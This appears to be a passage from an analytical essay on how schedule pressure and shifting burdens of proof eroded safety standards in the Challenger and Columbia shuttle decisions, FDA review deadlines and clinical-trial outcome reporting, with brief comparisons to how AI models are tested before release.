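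NASA's managers challenged the advice. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from launching until April. The technical objections had some merit, because gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest for delay, could not quantify the danger.

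Thiokol asked for a five-minute break and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch, and Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were inconclusive. The senior officials who made the final decision did not know about the dispute. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known of the engineers' advice.

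Contractors normally had to show at a readiness review that their hardware was ready to fly, but Boisjoly testified that on the night before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said that he too had started looking for proof that the motor would fail, which he could not find, and that he realised only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed. The standard changed without any announcement, because NASA's managers questioned the case for waiting much harder than the case for launching.

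When the data are inconclusive, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. Thiokol could not show whether the seals would work or fail at 26 degrees. Under the usual standard, which requires proof of safety, the launch would have waited. It went ahead because the standard had been reversed to require proof that the seals would fail. Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 followed the usual standard.

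Thiokol could have made a better case with data it already had. The managers looked only at flights with damaged seals, and temperature made no obvious difference among those. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between segments, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about one in 300. Nobody could have used this comparison to predict what would happen at 26°F, but it would have made the objection to launching much harder to dismiss.

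### Columbia and the 2004 deadline

A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank destroyed Columbia. The original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew, and designers built the heat shield to withstand only tiny impacts. Debris nevertheless damaged the shuttle on every flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers came to regard the damage as a repair job between flights.

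By then, any problem that NASA labelled an In-Flight Anomaly had to be resolved before the next launch or proven not to threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers had given this label to all three earlier foam losses they knew of from the bipod ramp, a hand-carved piece of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. They had not noticed two others.

On 7 October 2002 another piece of the ramp came off and gouged the insulation on a booster. The group studying launch photographs recommended the usual label. Managers instead assigned an "action", a task to find the cause and propose a fix. They asked for a report by 5 December, after the next launch, scheduled for 10 November. NASA later moved the due date again, to after Columbia's planned return from the following flight. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the same ramp struck its left wing.

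The lower classification also kept the problem out of Columbia's readiness review. Programme rules did not require managers to discuss open actions at that review, and the review documents did not mention the October foam loss.

Managers had discussed the foam loss on 31 October, at the review for the November flight. They heard that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, and NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that the foam ramp would stay intact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted seven ramp foam losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, about ten times the rate the safety office had estimated. Two of those losses were discovered only after the accident, but the office had also left out three that NASA already knew about.

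NASA was also working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, for launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. The date came from a 2001 plan that limited the shuttle to four station flights a year, and at first managers found it realistic. But the station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing support from the White House and Congress if it missed the date. NASA kept the date even as flights slipped, and eventually had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the deadline, and managers added shifts and reduced some testing.

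If the November flight had slipped past early December, the station's crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. Some senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the Board found the workforce's contrary account more convincing. It was more cautious about the foam decision, writing that the schedule "appears to have influenced" it. Managers lowered the classification of a familiar fault just when stopping to fix it would have disrupted the schedule most, which supports that conclusion, although growing indifference to foam could also explain the decision. Node 2 finally launched in October 2007.

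### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When engineers found unexpected damage, they studied it and found a reason to accept it. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted instead of the original design, which allowed none. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It is a form of goal drift in which people may not realise they are breaking a standard, because each anomaly they accept becomes part of it. In her account, managers followed NASA's procedures, including the one for waivers, and still reached a disastrous decision.

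Knowingly breaking a rule under pressure is different, because the manager knows that the launch does not meet the standard and goes ahead anyway to keep the date.

There is good evidence for Vaughan's view. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, because he expected the backup ring to seal if the primary failed in the first 170 milliseconds. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail on the history of seal damage and still concluded that it was safe to fly. People who believe they are breaking the rules seldom brief their superiors so fully. After the accident, Mulloy maintained that the cold launch had violated no launch rule and needed no waiver. NASA later called a problem "in family" if staff had seen it before and thought they understood it, so a fault could look safer each time it recurred.

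Her account fits the years of accepted damage better than it fits the last few weeks before the launch. Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself, but word of it did not reach the programme manager, although the rules required it to. Russell asked to close a problem that he knew Thiokol had not solved. The night before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualified limits. After that warning, the managers had little reason to consider the decision routine. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "to accommodate a major customer".

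The sociologist Charles Perrow criticised Vaughan's account in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He thought that explaining the launch by culture obscured the use of power, since managers had overruled the engineers. His objection is strong for the evening before the launch but weaker for the earlier years, when most of the engineers also accepted the damage.

The two explanations can both be true. After years of accepted damage, the engineers had no firm standard to appeal to when they came under pressure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described how NASA altered its criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments" so that it could certify flights in time. Punishing people who knowingly break rules would not stop this kind of drift, so someone also has to compare each new case with the original requirement, as Congress forced the Pentagon to do with costs.

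### What NASA changed

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that funding for much of the safety staff still came from the programmes they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, that would control technical requirements, approve any waivers of them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such an authority in 2005 and later divided its work among engineering, safety and crew health.

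On the first flight after the Columbia accident, in July 2005, a large piece of foam again came off the tank but missed the shuttle. This time NASA stopped flying for almost a year.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against the next shuttle launch because other foam fittings on the tank still needed a redesign. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would increase schedule pressure later. The two officials did not try to block the launch, partly because they accepted his argument about shelter. The shuttle returned safely.

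The new arrangement therefore did not stop Griffin from launching over his experts' objections. But he knew about them and took responsibility for the decision, and the public heard about the disagreement before the launch. In 1986, the officials who approved the launch did not know there had been a disagreement.

The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms made it safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8 per cent. Even if the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about 67 per cent.

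## Review deadlines and pre-specified outcomes in medicine

NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, too few losses to measure how much schedule pressure adds to the risk of an accident. Medicine has more data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, has worked to fixed deadlines since the 1990s, and researchers can look up what later happened to hundreds of the drugs it approved. Medical researchers also commit in advance to what a trial will measure by registering it, and others have checked whether they kept to it.

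### The FDA's review clock

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups. Drug companies would pay fees that allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency would aim to review each application within a fixed time after its submission. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative or significantly improves on existing treatments. In 1997 the standard limit fell to ten months.

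*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why review deadlines put pressure on the FDA. The agency has to review nine out of ten drugs on time, and if it falls short it may lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. A drug that has already missed its deadline can no longer help the agency reach that target, so the agency has less reason to hurry it. The deadline formally requires a decision, not an approval, so the FDA can also meet it by turning an application down, which sends the work back to the company.

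The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Those 14 months are a long time for a patient who has no other treatment, though some of the reduction was probably due to the new reviewers rather than the deadlines.

The deadlines also changed when approvals happened. For 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter and colleagues estimated the FDA's monthly approval rate among drugs still under review. Under the six-month deadline, the rate was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and nearly twelve times as high as in month eight. Before the deadlines existed, the rate in month six was lower than in either of those months. For standard drugs, approvals surged in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month 10 after the deadline was shortened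 to 10 months. That shift is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching, because it is hard to see why the drugs themselves would have become ready two months earlier just then.

### Safety problems in drugs approved near the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before their FDA review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding the same year. The 2012 study covered a longer period and compared drugs approved in the deadline month or the month before with drugs approved at any other time. Most of its results come from 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006.

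| Problem after approval | Drugs approved near the deadline, compared with others | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, a serious safety warning on the label | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Maker stops selling a form of the drug | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

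The intervals and the ratio for alerts follow from the paper's coefficients and standard errors. All the results except the last are statistically significant.

These ratios are large but imprecise. Suppose 2 in every 100 drugs approved at other times eventually leave the market for safety reasons. An odds ratio of 6.92 would mean about 12 in every 100 for drugs approved near the deadline, but the interval runs from about 3 to 39 in every 100. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the estimate a lot.

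The FDA did not randomly assign drugs to approval near a deadline, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The comparison group includes drugs approved quickly, perhaps because the evidence was unusually clear, and drugs approved late, perhaps after the FDA had demanded more data. Both kinds might be safer than average even if the FDA did not rush the drugs it approved near a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. They also compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and report that this supported their result. This comparison addresses the suspicion that drugs needing ten or twelve months of review are simply riskier, but they accept that they cannot rule out unmeasured differences.

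Some researchers suspect that FDA review deadlines cause harm in the final weeks, when the agency settles the label's wording and consults outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a rush to finalise labels at the end of a review. A drug can be worth approving and still do harm if its label omits a warning. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, but there is only weak evidence that this was especially true near the deadline.

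Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, writing from the FDA's side, make a serious criticism of the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding such variables, they found the link to be "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli, who had also answered the 2008 paper, had an interest in defending the agency's decisions, and Carpenter had an interest in defending his earlier finding.

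A result that loses significance after corrections and new controls is fragile, which is unsurprising with so few withdrawals. But having so few cases also makes a real effect hard to detect, so the loss of significance does not show that the deadlines were harmless. The bunching is well established, while the effect on safety remains plausible but disputed. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a recent review, still describes it as a "potential link".

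### Surges before year-ends and holidays

Some of the best support for the safety effect comes from dates unrelated to the review clock. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 per cent of them, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in the Asian countries rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither group's approvals surged before the other's holiday.

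None of these regulators seems to have had a formal calendar-year target, and the FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September. The most likely explanation is that people want to finish pending work before a break. The December surge was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs in earlier months.

Drugs approved just before these dates had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was worse in the busiest Decembers. This comparison avoids part of the problem with the earlier one, since a drug's riskiness should not depend on how close its approval falls to a holiday. The researchers found no sign that regulators saved difficult drugs for December or that companies timed their applications to arrive then. The safety data are weaker, because doctors and patients report only some side effects, and drugs taken by more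 people attract more reports.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that haste leads to more drug approvals, rather than more rejections, because the number of approvals is visible immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that everyone can see a missed formal review deadline, but the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and slow to emerge. Shortened tests of AI models have a similar bias towards approval.

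Cohen and colleagues make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many people benefited from getting the drugs. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm, but that would be a reason to relax the standard for every drug, not only for those that come up for approval in December. Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or holding some of the drugs approved in busy periods for a second review before the final go-ahead.

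### Why trials name their main outcome in advance

The 1997 law that shortened the FDA's review deadlines also created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record a trial's design and the outcomes it will measure. Deadlines make it harder for a regulator to keep waiting for better evidence. Specifying outcomes in advance counters that pressure by making it harder for researchers to claim success with the evidence they have.

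Researchers need this restraint because a trial produces many results. Suppose a drug has no effect, and a trial measures 14 outcomes, such as heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. Under the usual statistical test, each has about a 1 in 40 chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the 14 results are independent, the chance that at least one shows a benefit is 1 − (39/40)¹⁴, or about 30 per cent. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but researchers can raise it by measuring each outcome at several times or combining outcomes in different ways.

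Before a trial begins, researchers name a primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment, and treat all other outcomes as secondary. They may later discover that they chose badly, and CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that 585 journals endorse, allows them to change an outcome if the published paper declares the change and gives the reason. The registered outcome is therefore a baseline with a simple form of change control.

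### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines whether registration affected the results of 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. One trial in each group showed significant harm.

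The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but registration is not the only possible cause. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so any other change around 2000 fits the data equally well. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow them to infer a cause.

They consider several other explanations. About the same share of trials used a placebo before 2000 (60 per cent) and after (64 per cent), which counts against the idea that later trials faced tougher competition from existing drugs. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but that should have favoured positive results if it had any effect. US regulators had already approved all of the treatments, which makes it less likely that researchers were running out of good drugs to test. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a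 new treatment has less room to improve heart patients' chances if they already do well. Another possible explanation is that the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing and running its trials.

The paper's list of trials suggests that a shift to outcomes that are harder to change explains little of the decline. Many of the earlier successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the risk of death. But among trials whose primary outcome was death, a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, roughly 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000, compared with 1 of 21 afterwards.

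The best evidence for registration comes from the later group. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have reported success in almost half of the trials, which is not far from the earlier rate of 57 per cent, though some might not have done so. The earlier researchers had more freedom, because seven of their 30 papers did not specify a primary outcome.

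The timing of the registrations weakens the case. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if researchers had registered it before publication, even if the trial had already started. By the dates in their list, at least 12 of the 25 later trials began before Congress created the registry in 1997, so researchers must have registered those trials partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up their results, but it could not have influenced how they first designed the trials.

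More recent studies give some context but do not repeat the comparison. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome, so the NHLBI's 8 per cent may be unusually low. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials and reports that the share without a significant primary result rose from 60 per cent in 2010–2015 to 75 per cent in 2021–2025. The 60 per cent figure rests on only five trials, and all 35 trials date from after registration had become a normal requirement.

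### The COMPare audit

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether registration had ended the switching of outcomes. In late 2015, a group based mainly at the University of Oxford took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks and compared each paper with the plan the trial's researchers had made before starting. The group used the trial's protocol where one was public and the registry entry otherwise. If a paper declared a change, the group counted the outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change.

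The 67 trials had pre-specified 97 primary outcomes. The papers reported 74 of them correctly, reported four in another form and left out 19. They also omitted 45 per cent of the secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without declaring them, an average of 5.4 per trial. CONSORT requires papers to declare new outcomes, but these papers declared only about 14 per cent of all the outcomes they added.

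The group found discrepancies in 58 of the trials and sent the journal a short correction letter about each one. The letters were factual and contained no speculation about motives.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, online at once |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online at once |
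| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The two journals with the best record on primary outcomes published none of the letters. Their papers still had many other discrepancies, and those in the *New England Journal* reported fewer than half of the promised secondary outcomes. The group credits only the *BMJ* with issuing a formal correction, for one trial.

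All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, but not all their editors considered this binding. The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It also said that it lacked the space to print every outcome, although the papers in the audit had reported hundreds of outcomes that had not been pre-specified. *JAMA* considered errors in a registry entry mainly a matter for the people who run the registry.

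Editors at *Annals* made the best argument against the audit. They had learned from experience that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice, and they wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers should be able to correct a bad plan, but CONSORT already allows this, and the letters objected only to changes that the papers had not declared. The auditors followed the same rule when they added two measures at the end of their own study and said so in the paper.

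The audit covered only a short period at five journals, and a count of discrepancies does not show how many of them misled anyone. A researcher may, for example, drop a minor measure because a machine broke down. Earlier work gives more reason for concern. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies, in which the typical study found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31 per cent of trials. Eight of the studies examined the direction of the changes and found that the changes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

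These findings also make the heart-disease trials harder to interpret. Registration was routine by 2015, yet nearly a quarter of primary outcomes were not reported as planned. One likely difference is that the NHLBI was directly involved in most of the later heart trials and had its own reasons to care whether researchers did what they had registered. An ordinary trial may have nobody in that position except a journal editor, who has many other things to check.

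### Who makes the comparison

The New England Journal said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registry entry and protocol. This is true in principle, but the comparison took the auditors between one and seven hours per trial, and a second researcher and a senior academic then checked the work. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol written before the trial began. For one trial, the auditors found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period, so a reader would have had to decide which set to compare with the paper.

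The comparison can also require expert knowledge. In one hepatitis C trial, the researchers had promised to report whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The auditors noted that this result was missing. Editors at the New England Journal insisted that it was there, but they were looking at a result from the fourth week of the 12-week treatment. A patient who is clear of the virus while taking the drug may relapse after stopping, so the earlier result does not show whether the virus stayed undetectable after treatment.

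A public record of the original standard is therefore useful only if someone has the time, skill and motive to compare it with what happened. Readers of Anthropic's public change log, for example, have to do most of that work themselves. Journals could shift the work to authors, who can do it most easily, by requiring a table that lists every registered outcome, where the paper reports it and why any are missing. Editors would still have to check some of the tables and reject papers that failed. In 2015, two of the five journals would not print a letter pointing out the discrepancies.
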